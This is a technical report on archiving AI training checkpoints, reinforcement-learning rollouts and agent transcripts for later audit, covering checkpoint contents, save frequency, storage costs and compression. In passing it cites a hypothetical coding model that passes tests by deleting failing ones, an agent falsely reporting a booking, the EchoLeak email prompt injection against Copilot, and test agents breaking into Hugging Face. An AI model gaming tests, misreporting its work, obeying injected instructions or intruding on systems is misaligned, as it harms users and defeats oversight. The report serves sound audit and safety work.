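# Keeping snapshots of AI training runs and agent state for later audit

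## What is saved during training and agent work, and what an audit needs from it

AI developers save copies of a model during training, mostly so they can resume after a crash, and delete most copies once newer ones exist. Many also log what their AI agents do. An audit archive is the part of this material that a developer deliberately keeps so that someone can determine months later what a model or agent did and what caused it. The contents of the archive depend on how models learn and how agents act.

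### How training changes a model

A large language model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's models, has 405 billion parameters. Parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

Training runs in steps, and *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on saving models during training, names the parts of a step. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. The training program then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fell short. The backward pass works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and the parameter update makes those small changes. The new values replace the old ones in memory, so the earlier model is lost unless someone copied it.

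Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the examples are text from the web, books and program code, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted each next word or word fragment. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader (such as a set of tests or a second model) gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The update then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. An attempt, together with its reasoning, actions and reward, is called a rollout.

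This difference matters to an investigator because pretraining text existed before the run, and a developer who kept the data set can look at it again. Rollouts are generated during the run, by a version of the model that may last only a few steps, so someone has to store them at the time. It can also be hard to tell which version produced a rollout. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems in which the machines that update the parameters and the machines that generate rollouts hold different states and may fall out of sync. A rollout can therefore come from slightly older parameters than the ones it is used to update.

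A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step of the run, and it normally contains more than the parameters. *LayerCheck* adds the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter), configuration files and the state of the random number generator, because training cannot resume properly without them.

### Why an agent is more than its model

A language model on its own only turns text into text. An AI agent is a model joined to software, called a harness or scaffold, that carries out the commands in the model's output, such as opening a web page or running a program. The harness adds the results to the model's next input and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

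An agent's state consists of its context (all the text available to the model at a given moment), its memory (notes carried over from earlier sessions), the files and running programs it can access, and its tools and credentials. Changes to this state can completely change the agent's behaviour even when the model's parameters stay fixed.

EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could make the assistant reveal confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Copies of the underlying model saved before and after the email would be identical. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that the public advisories describe the flaw but leave out the details that would explain why the assistant complied. To explain that, an investigator would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts,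 the model's reasoning and output, and the change log of the defences that should have caught the attack.

An agent picks its tools, data sources and helper agents while it works, so the combination behind an incident may last only minutes and may never have occurred in testing. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to store the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. For memory and outside data, they accept a version number where versions exist, but ask for a full copy of anything the agent can write to. They would also record which tools the agent used, as distinct from those available to it, and whose identity it used for each call. Their list covers attacks on agents, though they expect their description of the agent to be useful for other incidents too. The list is based on input from 23 experts, not on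 a trial of whether investigators with these records reach the right answer.

An agent's transcript is the stored record of what it read, reasoned, did and received. To learn what happened, an investigator also has to look at the systems the agent touched, because the agent's own report may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

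### Three purposes of saving state

Engineers usually save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a crash. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates the cost of failures in training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 graphics processors. With a save every 30 minutes, a failure loses an average of 15 minutes of work on every processor, or 4,096 processor-hours in total. Meta reported 419 failures, and *Checkmate* puts the repeated work at up to $15 million at Google Cloud's prices. Losses on this scale give engineers a strong reason to save often. But once a newer checkpoint is safely on disk, the older one is no longer needed for recovery, so they have almost no reason to keep it.

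Training software can be set to keep only some checkpoints. AMD's guide *Checkpoint management* lists a setting for the program TorchTitan that keeps only the most recent checkpoints, with ten as the listed value. PyTorch's documentation for its reinforcement learning library describes a similar rotation, which keeps the newest few checkpoints and, optionally, the best one by a chosen measure.

To release a model or serve it to customers, a developer needs only the parameters of one finished version and the configuration to run them. It does not need the optimizer state or anything saved at earlier training steps. A company can therefore keep every model it has released and still have nothing from partway through the training runs that produced them.

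Of the reasons to save checkpoints, later examination is the hardest to plan for, because nobody knows in advance which moment will matter. Suppose a developer trains a coding model for ten weeks, saves a checkpoint every half hour and keeps the latest ten. This works well for crash recovery, since no failure loses more than half an hour of training. In the fourth week, the model starts to pass its tests by deleting the ones that fail, and the grader rewards this. Staff notice two months after release. By then they have only the released model and ten checkpoints from about the last five hours of the run, all of which show the same behavior. They cannot tell whether it began in week four or week eight, and they have no earlier checkpoint from which to retrain with a better grader.

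Saving once a day would stretch those ten checkpoints to ten days, still far short of week four. The developer would need to keep some checkpoints permanently, which is already an ordinary option. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer*, part of the software the research institute Ai2 uses to train its models, separates permanent checkpoints from ephemeral ones. By default, it saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps. Users can add ephemeral ones at shorter intervals, and the program deletes these as it saves new ones. With permanent checkpoints, the developer in the example could at least find the week, but finding the cause would also require the rollouts and their rewards, which a copy of the model does not contain.

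### What an investigator asks

A harmless case illustrates these questions. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Staff later found the habit concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality is set by a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To find this pattern, OpenAI needed records of live use that included the model version and the personality setting.

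The staff then compared saved reinforcement learning outputs for the same task, with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets they audited. This would have been much harder to see if the log had held only each answer's total score.

The goblins also turned up without the Nerdy prompt. Staff tracked how often they were mentioned during training with and without the prompt, found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. They also found creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and traced a loop in which a model's own rewarded outputs become training material. It is reasonable to infer that the habit spread, but the parallel rise doesn't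 prove it. A stricter test would be a branch run, a new training run started from an old checkpoint with one thing changed, in this case the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

The evidence on the fix is mixed too. OpenAI retired the personality in March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, but that drop reflects the removal of a prompt and gives little evidence of whether the corrected training worked. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, so it showed the habit even more strongly, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction. The inquiry had started in November, so records kept for only a few weeks would have been gone before it finished.

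Other investigations ask much the same things, usually about worse behaviour. The table matches each question to the material that can answer it.

| Question | Artefact it needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted, and in what set-up? | The exact version and its stored parameters; system prompt, harness version and settings | Nobody can test the system that acted, only its successor |
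| What did it have in front of it? | The full context at each step, with memory and files as they stood then | An attacker's hidden instruction can pass for the model's own choice |
| What did it do, and on whose authority? | The transcript, tool and credential records, and the state of the affected systems afterwards | The agent's own report is the only evidence |
| When did the behaviour begin? | Checkpoints, or stored rollouts, from across the whole training run | The start could lie anywhere before release |
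| What in training reinforced it? | Rollouts with each reward listed separately, the grader's code, training data and change logs | A suspected cause stays a suspicion |
| Did the fix work? | Checkpoints from before and after the fix, the same test tasks for both, and ideally a branch run | Fewer complaints may have some other explanation |

Checkpoints and stored rollouts can both show when a behaviour appeared, but they are poor substitutes for each other. Rollouts cover only the tasks included in training, while an investigator can test an old checkpoint on new tasks, including ones nobody had thought of during the run. However, the checkpoint does not record which answers earned a reward.

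Transcripts of an agent's reasoning and actions are the most widely useful of the records because, in the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, they can point to causes in the agent's design, its surroundings or its handling of the task. Ezell and colleagues caution, however, that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. For causes that lie in training, they ask developers to keep documentation and a change log for each new version. These records can help an investigator decide where to look, but they cannot show the week in which a habit took hold.

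### Who asks

The developer's own staff are normally the first to investigate and have the easiest access, as the goblin inquiry shows, but they work for the company whose choices are in question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent auditors whose findings users, investors, insurers and policymakers could rely on. These auditors would see non-public material, including training processes and model internals, and would conduct a fresh review after a serious incident. Such a review starts after the event, so even auditors with full access could not examine a checkpoint the developer had already deleted.

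Some laws already require companies to report serious incidents to regulators, who mostly need the chain of events and its cause. Courts may demand more than this. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish records good enough to reproduce an incident from forensic evidence fit for legal proceedings. An engineer trying to reproduce a fault can use any copy that runs, but a litigant may have to show that nobody has altered the copy.

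Injured third parties are in the weakest position, because someone else holds most of the evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff then reviewed rollouts from training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to cover. Hugging Face could search its own servers, but OpenAI held the record of the agents' reasoning.

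## What a training checkpoint must contain and how it is written

Engineers design checkpoints so that a run restarted after a crash continues exactly as if it had never stopped. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists the conditions for this. The restarted run must receive the same batches of examples and the same random numbers, start from the same model state under the same configuration, and use operations that always give the same output for the same input. The model and its loss then match those of an uninterrupted run at every step. An investigator who wants to repeat part of a run months later needs all of this and a record of the program and the machines. Engineers restarting a run after a crash don't need that record because the program and machines are still in place.

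### What exact resumption needs

The weights are not enough on their own, because each update also depends on earlier ones. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. One (m) averages the recent gradients, which are the directions of change that the backward pass computes, and the other (v) averages their squares. In its simplest form, Adam does the following at each step:

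m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here w is the parameter, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The learning rate usually follows a schedule, rising at the start of the run and falling later, while β₁, β₂ and ε are fixed settings. A run restarted with the right weights but with m and v at zero takes different steps from the original, even on identical data.

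| Missing item | What an investigator can still do | What is lost or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Read logs and stored rollouts; retrain to that step from an earlier checkpoint | Testing the model as it was at that step |
| Optimizer state | Run any test on the model | Continuing the run exactly, since the averages have to build up again |
| Learning-rate schedule and step number | Run any test; continue with a guessed schedule | How strongly each later batch changed the model |
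| Random-number states | Run any test; repeat the training approximately | The same random choices, such as the order of examples |
| Position in the data stream | Run any test; search the data set as a whole | Which examples came just before a change |
| Code version | Run any test, given software that can load the model | Whether a bug in the training program caused the behaviour |
| Configuration | Run tests, if engineers can work out the model's design from its weights | Which settings and data mixture applied |
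| Hardware layout | Run any test; continue on other machines | Whether a faulty machine damaged particular parameters |

The weights and the software to run them are therefore enough to answer most questions about what a model did at a given step. The remaining items matter for questions about cause, and small gaps in them are easy to overlook. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, took unusual care to document a model that recognises plant diseases. They recorded a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) for each of 109,107 images and for the finished model file. But their training notebook did not record the optimizer settings β₁, β₂ and ε, and they no longer have the full program that divided the images into training and test sets. Anyone with the archive can check which images the model learned from, but cannot be sure of repeating the training exactly.

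A checkpoint should record the hardware layout because it can help engineers trace a fault to a particular machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at Meta in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty server by identifying the machine that held those parameters. With only the weights, they would have seen the damage but could not have traced it.

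Their training system trains 10 to 20 copies of the model side by side, each on its own share of the examples, and combines the gradients at every step. If one copy fails, the others continue without it, so the amount of data used in each step varies. The system saves each copy's position in the data at every step, so a failed copy can resume without skipping or repeating examples. To reconstruct a particular update, an investigator would also need to know which copies contributed to it.

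### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so restoring the model and its place in a data set restores only part of the run. The developer also has to keep the environments in which the model attempted its tasks, the graders, the weight given to each reward, and the rollouts. If a grader is a model, the developer has to keep its parameters and instructions too. Without the grader, an investigator can see from the rollouts and scores what training rewarded, but can't find out how the grader would have scored a different answer. If only the rollouts are missing, the investigator can use the environments and grader to generate similar attempts, but can't recover the ones that changed the model.

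An agent's environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer in which it can edit files and run programs. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the state of a rollout as the log of the model's context, the sandbox's files and its running programs, all captured at the same moment. A log alone cannot be used to restart a rollout from the middle because it lacks the files and running programs.

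Zhou and colleagues also show that a fault in the environment can change what the model learns. In one test, they made a sandbox report that it had run out of memory. The model treated this as part of its task, changed its next action and never reached the real bug. They injected faults with a probability of only 0.5%, but because each attempt involves many actions, about 9% of attempts were affected, and the model's test scores during training visibly changed. Unless the developer keeps the infrastructure's error logs alongside the rollouts, an investigator may mistake a reaction to a fault for behavior that the reward encouraged.

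The environments vary within a run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on one of its models, describes training across several versions of the coding agent Claude Code and several other harnesses, with demand for millions of sandboxes at once. If an agent crashes its environment, the system counts the attempt as a failure and reports this to the training program. Each rollout therefore needs a label with its harness version, and the archive needs to include the rule for scoring crashes as well as the ordinary grader.

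DeepSeek's engineers used to need a log of the agents' commands for recovery. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains that when the training job lost its processors partway through a rollout, the system followed the log to return the agent to where it had been, reusing recorded results so that no command ran twice. Since V4.1, the agents have run outside that job and keep their state when it stops. DeepSeek may well still keep the log, but recovery no longer depends on it, so its use in an audit would have to be reason enough to keep it.

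### How large a checkpoint is

A common training scheme stores each parameter at two levels of precision. The model computes with a 16-bit copy, which takes 2 bytes. Updates go to a 32-bit master copy, which takes 4 bytes, because many updates are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. Adam's two averages take another 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes (TB) for a model with a trillion parameters, compared with 2 TB for the 16-bit weights alone.

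Published sizes are close to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter. That figure leaves out the 16-bit copy, which a program can recreate by rounding the master copy. *BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.3 TB for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter.

| What the checkpoint stores | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
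|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights, master copy and two 8-bit averages | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 8 TB |
| Weights, master copy and one 32-bit average | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 10 TB |
| Master copy and two 32-bit averages | 4 + 8 = 12 | 12 TB |
| Weights, master copy and two 32-bit averages | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 14 TB |

Muon, a newer training algorithm, keeps one average instead of Adam's two. Developers often use Muon for most of a model and a version of Adam for the rest, so *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) counts the two groups of parameters separately. If Muon handled 90% of the parameters, the full checkpoint would take 10.4 bytes per parameter.

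Storing values at lower precision also saves space, but its effect on an audit depends on when the rounding happens. If the training algorithm works with 8-bit averages, an 8-bit checkpoint records them exactly. Peng and colleagues round the averages to 8 bits only when they save, so a resumed run starts from a slightly different state.

Keeping only the 16-bit weights of an old checkpoint frees six-sevenths of its space but makes it impossible to resume the run exactly.

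### How a save works

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), so the training program splits the parameters and optimizer state into shards across many accelerators. All the shards in a checkpoint should come from the same step. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls this a globally consistent checkpoint, which must include data in the servers' ordinary memory as well as on the GPUs.

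The program therefore waits until an update is complete. Each GPU then copies its shard to its server's ordinary memory (host memory), which typically takes seconds. Training resumes once the copying is finished, and a background process writes the copies to storage. Engineers call this asynchronous saving.

*Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of models for video and robotics, describes a current system of this kind. A separate process writes the checkpoints and uses its own communication channel, so it doesn't delay messages between GPUs. During the first save, the system plans which GPU will write which data, and it reuses that plan for later saves. If several GPUs hold the same data, only one writes it. Saves took 72 seconds on average for the smaller model and 167 seconds for the larger one, though the slowest took 736 seconds. With a save every 30 minutes, asynchronous writing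 shortened training by 4% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one, compared with stopping for every write.

A crash during a save can leave a new checkpoint with some of its shards missing. A safe system writes the new checkpoint beside the old one and marks it complete only once every shard has arrived, so a restart does not load a partial one. In an example from Peng and colleagues, four GPUs save every 20 steps, and one fails while copying its shard at step 100. On restart, the GPUs compare the latest step each has saved, discard the incomplete checkpoint and go back to step 80.

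Loading a checkpoint is harder when the machines have changed, which is likely by the time of an audit. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), developers typically save the weights as one combined file, while each GPU writes its own shard of the optimizer state. The combined file loads on any suitable machine, but the optimizer shards fit only the original number of GPUs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* describes a separate program that reshapes the shards before the run resumes.

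Random-number states are harder to split across a different number of GPUs. *Cosmos 3* stores one for each GPU process, and a process that finds no saved state under its number keeps the state it already has. A run restarted on more GPUs could therefore continue without an error but with different random numbers. Continuing is sensible for crash recovery, but an investigator trying to repeat a run exactly would want the software to stop or at least record the substitution.

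Some checkpoints don't match the model as it was at any training step. *LayerCheck* saves a layer only after it has changed enough, and after a crash, it rebuilds the full model from the latest copy of each layer. In its tests, the loss after a restart stayed within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run. That is good enough to continue training, but the rebuilt model mixes layers from different steps, so an investigator could not use it to show how the model behaved at any one step.

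### How often to save for crash recovery

Saving often costs training time, and saving rarely means repeating more work after each crash. Suppose a save stops training for time C, the program saves every T, and failures come on average every M. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the run. A failure loses half an interval on average, so repeated work takes up T/(2M). The total loss is

C/T + T/(2M)

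and it is smallest where its derivative is zero, that is, where C/T² = 1/(2M). This gives

T = √(2 × C × M)

In 2024, Meta reported 419 failures over 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). If a save stops training for one minute, the best interval between saves is T = √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 5% of the run. Saving every 30 minutes would raise the total time lost only from 10.4% to 11.4%, so the exact interval matters little near the optimum.

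Asynchronous saving shortens the best interval between checkpoints, because C includes only the time training is stopped. With a five-second stop, the formula gives an interval of less than six minutes. The slowest *Cosmos 3* save took more than twice that long to reach storage, so in practice write speed may limit how often checkpoints can be saved.

Salpekar and colleagues report newer data from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight GPUs. On the same assumption, Llama 3's training run had about 3.9 per 1,000 servers per day, so individual servers seem to have become more reliable. As a rough check, *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a typical GPU fails once in 80,000 to 100,000 hours. Across 32,000 GPUs, that is one GPU failure every 2.5 to 3.1 hours, not counting faults in other components.

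| Training job | Mean time between failures | Best interval if a save costs one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 18 minutes |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Projection for 131,072 GPUs, cited by Kim and colleagues | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 18-minute figure also comes from Salpekar and colleagues. The number of GPUs alone does not explain it, because scaling up the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job would give a failure about every 50 minutes.

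At this size the simple formula becomes less reliable, because restarting takes up so much of the time between failures. *SPARe* (2026) gives a version that includes the restart time R:

T = C + √(C² + 2C(M + R))

With Meta's 18 minutes between failures and 10 minutes to restart, a one-minute save gives a checkpoint interval of about eight and a half minutes. But changing the interval doesn't shorten the restarts, which take up 10 of every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues therefore have a failed copy of the model fetch its state directly from a healthy one, which they estimate raises productive time from 44% to 80%. Their system writes a full checkpoint to storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, mainly in case the whole system has to restart.

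Kim and colleagues' design avoids even the fetch when a training process fails but its hardware still works. A separate process on the same server holds the model state, and a standby process takes over using that state. The design still needs ordinary checkpoints for when the hardware fails. Both designs make recovery less dependent on stored checkpoints, so a developer who fills an audit archive with checkpoints saved for crash recovery may have fewer to choose from.

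### From recovery checkpoint to audit record

Saving every 19 minutes for 54 days produces about 4,000 checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint takes 14 TB, so the full set would fill 56,000 TB, and nearly all of it would be useless for recovery. Scality's *Model Checkpoint Storage*, a guide from a storage vendor, suggests keeping every checkpoint for a week and full ones for a month, then deleting all but published models. The rule suits engineers who want to undo a recent mistake, but it would not have preserved the checkpoints from week four of the coding model's run in the earlier example.

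To keep one of these saves as an audit record, the developer first has to exempt it from automatic deletion. The save should hold the complete state from a single step, with a hash for every shard so that a later reader can detect damaged or missing files. The developer should store it with the exact code and software versions, the configuration, the list and order of the training data, and a record of which parameters were on which machines. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also include the rollouts that led up to that step, the environments that produced them, and the graders that scored them.

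The record also needs the run's restart history. If a run crashes at step 1,080 and resumes from step 1,000, it passes through 80 steps twice. Logs and rollouts from the first pass come from a version of the model that the developer abandoned. Without the restart history, an investigator could attribute them to the wrong version.

Engineers should also test the saved copy while the original run is still available, so they can replace any missing shard or setting. They should load the copy on different machines and check that it produces the same outputs as the original for a fixed set of inputs, allowing for small numerical differences between machines.

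## What an archive costs and how it can be made smaller

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model for 100 days and saves a full 14 TB checkpoint every 19 minutes. Keeping all of the roughly 7,600 checkpoints would take 106 petabytes (PB, each 1,000 TB). All the models and data sets on Hugging Face at the end of 2025 took up less than that, just over 76 PB, according to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Keeping one checkpoint a day would take only 1.4 PB.

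### What storage costs

Cloud companies charge for storage by the month, and the price depends mostly on how quickly the customer needs to read the data. Data Center Knowledge gives $0.023 per GB per month, or $23 per TB, as a typical price for ordinary storage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For data that customers read less than once a year, AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists its Deep Archive service at about $1 per TB per month.

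The table applies these prices to the example for five years. It ignores volume discounts, which would lower the figures for ordinary storage somewhat.

| What the developer keeps | Volume | Ordinary storage, five years | Deep archive, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 14 TB | $19,320 | $840 |
| One a day (100) | 1.4 PB | $1.9 million | $84,000 |
| Every 19-minute save (about 7,600) | 106 PB | $146 million | $6.4 million |

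Whether these sums are large depends on the cost of the run. For a $100 million run, keeping every save in ordinary storage would cost more than the training did. In deep archive, the same set would cost about 6% of the run, and the daily set less than 0.1%. Many runs cost far more. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates about $1.5 billion for a leading developer's run in 2026. At that price, keeping the full set in deep archive would add only 0.4%.

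To archive the full set, the developer would also need to upload about 12 GB per second for 100 days without a break, because each 14 TB checkpoint would have to be sent within 19 minutes. Archiving one checkpoint a day needs less than 0.2 GB per second.

### What it costs to read a checkpoint again

Deep archive is cheap partly because the customer has to wait. Retrieval from AWS takes 12 to 48 hours, depending on which of two speeds the customer chooses. At list prices, the faster one costs $20 per TB and the slower one $2.50, so restoring one 14 TB checkpoint costs $280 or $35. The customer also pays the ordinary storage rate for the restored copy, or $322 a month, according to AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page. Lan and colleagues read models from cloud storage at roughly 2 to 4 GB per second. At that rate, copying the restored checkpoint to a server would take one to two hours. A delay of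 a day or two hardly matters for an investigation that starts months after the event.

Moving the data out of the cloud costs more than restoring it. In one of AWS's examples, a transfer to the internet costs $0.09 per GB. At that rate, sending one 14 TB checkpoint to an outside auditor would cost $1,260, which is 50% more than storing it for five years. However, AWS charges nothing for transfers within the same region, even to another customer's account. An auditor who rents computers in the region where the archive is stored therefore avoids the fee, and the developer does not have to let model secrets leave that region.

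Deep Archive also charges for at least 180 days of storage, which comes to $84 per checkpoint. A developer who sent every checkpoint there and deleted most of them a week later would still pay about $640,000. It is cheaper to choose which checkpoints to keep while they are still on the training cluster's own disks.

### How many checkpoints to keep

To examine a moment between two checkpoints, someone has to load the earlier one and repeat the training from there. More checkpoints cost the developer more to store but make each replay cheaper. The following calculation finds the balance with the lowest total cost. It is an illustration made for this report, and its inputs are assumptions.

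Let N be the number of checkpoints, spaced evenly through the run. Let s be the cost of storing one for the whole period, R the cost of the run, and q the number of replays the developer expects. Each interval between checkpoints costs R/N to compute. If the moment of interest is equally likely to fall anywhere, a replay covers half an interval on average and costs R/(2N). The expected total is

N × s + q × R/(2N)

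The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

s − qR/(2N²) = 0

N = √(qR/(2s))

With s = $840, R = $100 million and q = 1, N is about 244, or one checkpoint every 9.8 hours. Storage and expected replay then cost $205,000 each, for a total of $410,000, or 0.4% of the run's cost. Daily checkpoints would be cheaper to store, but their expected replay would cost $500,000, for a total of $584,000.

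Keeping twice as many checkpoints as the formula gives, or half as many, raises the total by only 25%. Changes in the inputs have a larger effect.

| Change to the example | Checkpoints to keep | Interval | Storage plus expected replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 244 | 9.8 hours | $410,000 |
| Storage price doubles | 173 | 13.9 hours | $580,000 |
| Ordinary storage instead of deep archive | 51 | 47 hours | $2.0 million |
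| One chance in ten of a replay | 77 | 31 hours | $130,000 |
| Ten replays | 772 | 3.1 hours | $1.3 million |
| Run costs $1.5 billion | 945 | 2.5 hours | $1.6 million |

The number of replays is the hardest input to estimate, because developers publish no figures on how often they repeat part of a run for an investigation. But even a developer who expects one replay in ten runs should keep 77 checkpoints, far more than the ten typically kept for crash recovery.

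The calculation also assumes that repeating a step costs as much as it did the first time and that storage prices stay the same for five years. It leaves out engineers' time and the retrieval fees, which are small by comparison. More seriously, it doesn't account for investigators being able to test a stored checkpoint without replaying anything. Each extra checkpoint helps them narrow down roughly when a behaviour began, at almost no computing cost, which is a reason to keep more than 244.

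Snapshots should be evenly spaced only if every part of the run is equally likely to need a replay. Otherwise, applying the same reasoning to each part separately gives a square-root rule. If a day of reinforcement learning costs the same as a day of pretraining but is four times as likely to need a replay, the developer should save twice as often during reinforcement learning.

### The storage shortage of 2026

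The example uses list prices from a market where hardware has become much more expensive. ChannelNews' *Les disques durs entrent à leur tour dans une période de pénurie* reports that hard-drive prices rose by an average of 46% between September 2025 and January 2026. One 22 TB drive went from €336 to €558. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price.

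Hard drives are also in short supply. Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices* quotes Western Digital's chief executive telling investors that the company was "pretty much sold out for calendar 2026". ChannelNews reports that Seagate had allocated all its 2026 production of high-capacity drives to data centres.

If a developer stores the archive on its own hardware, the daily set would fill 64 of those 22 TB drives. These would have cost about €21,500 in September 2025 and €35,700 in January 2026, before any spare copies, servers or electricity. Complete storage systems have also become more expensive. Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that NetApp, which sells storage to companies, raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40%.

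AWS's list prices for ordinary storage and Deep Archive have not so far reflected the jump in drive prices, although TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains* reports that cloud companies have quietly raised the prices of some services. AWS's storage prices may rise later, which would make a five-year archive cost more. But because the formula for the best number of checkpoints contains a square root, doubling the storage price cuts that number by only 29%.

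The shortage of memory chips makes replays more expensive, which favors keeping more checkpoints. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and memory now makes up roughly 40–50% of the cost of the components in an AI accelerator. The best number of checkpoints depends on the price of storage relative to computing, so it would not change if both prices doubled.

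### Making checkpoints smaller

The easiest way to shrink a checkpoint is to leave out the 16-bit copy of the weights, which a program can recreate from the master copy. This cuts the checkpoint from 14 TB to 12 TB and loses nothing, provided the training program used ordinary rounding rather than random rounding.

#### Storing differences from a base

Consecutive checkpoints are similar, so a program can store one in full and record only the changes in the ones that follow. Peng and colleagues do this for the 16-bit weights. In one comparison of two consecutive steps, only 15% of these weights differed.

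The program BitSnap stores one bit per weight to mark whether it changed, followed by the new values of the changed weights. For n two-byte weights, of which c changed, this takes n/8 + 2c bytes instead of 2n. The file is at most 16 times smaller, when nothing changed. If 15% of the weights changed, it is nearly five times smaller, and if more than 15/16 changed, it is larger than the original. The method is lossless, meaning a program can recover the original numbers exactly.

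One step after the base, BitSnap came close to the 16-fold limit on GPT-2 Medium, a model with about 345 million parameters. Over the next ten steps, it still made the weights more than eight times smaller. An audit archive with a checkpoint every ten hours is very different, because thousands of steps may separate consecutive checkpoints, and far more of the weights will have changed by then. The method also applies to only 2 of the 14 bytes per parameter. Even at its best, it would reduce 14 TB to about 12.1 TB, which saves slightly less than dropping the 16-bit copy altogether.

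#### Rounding the optimizer state

The other 12 bytes are harder to reduce without losing information. Peng and colleagues sort the values of the master copy and the two averages into groups of similar size and replace each 32-bit value with an 8-bit code for its place in the group. The codes, labels and scaling factors together take up about half the original space. Using both methods would shrink the example's checkpoint from 14 TB to about 6.1 TB.

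This second method is lossy. When Peng and colleagues restarted GPT-2 Medium from a rounded checkpoint, the loss changed by about 4.5%. The 16-bit weights remain exact, so an investigator could still test the model as it was at that step, but a replay would no longer be exact. If the replay's result differed from the next saved checkpoint, the investigator could not easily tell whether the rounding or a gap in the records caused the difference.

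Peng and colleagues cite a more aggressive method that reportedly makes files up to 70 times smaller, but they warn that a run resumed from such a file can show a sudden jump in loss and need hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. An investigator looking for a small change in behaviour could mistake the effects of that jump for part of the original run.

#### Sharing tensors across models

A developer that keeps many versions of a model can look for similarities among all of them. Lan and colleagues split each model into tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its layers. Their system first removes exact duplicates. It then makes an 8 KB fingerprint of each remaining tensor, uses the fingerprints to predict which pairs are most alike, and stores one tensor of each pair as a difference from the other. Neighbouring tensors often have their best matches in different models.

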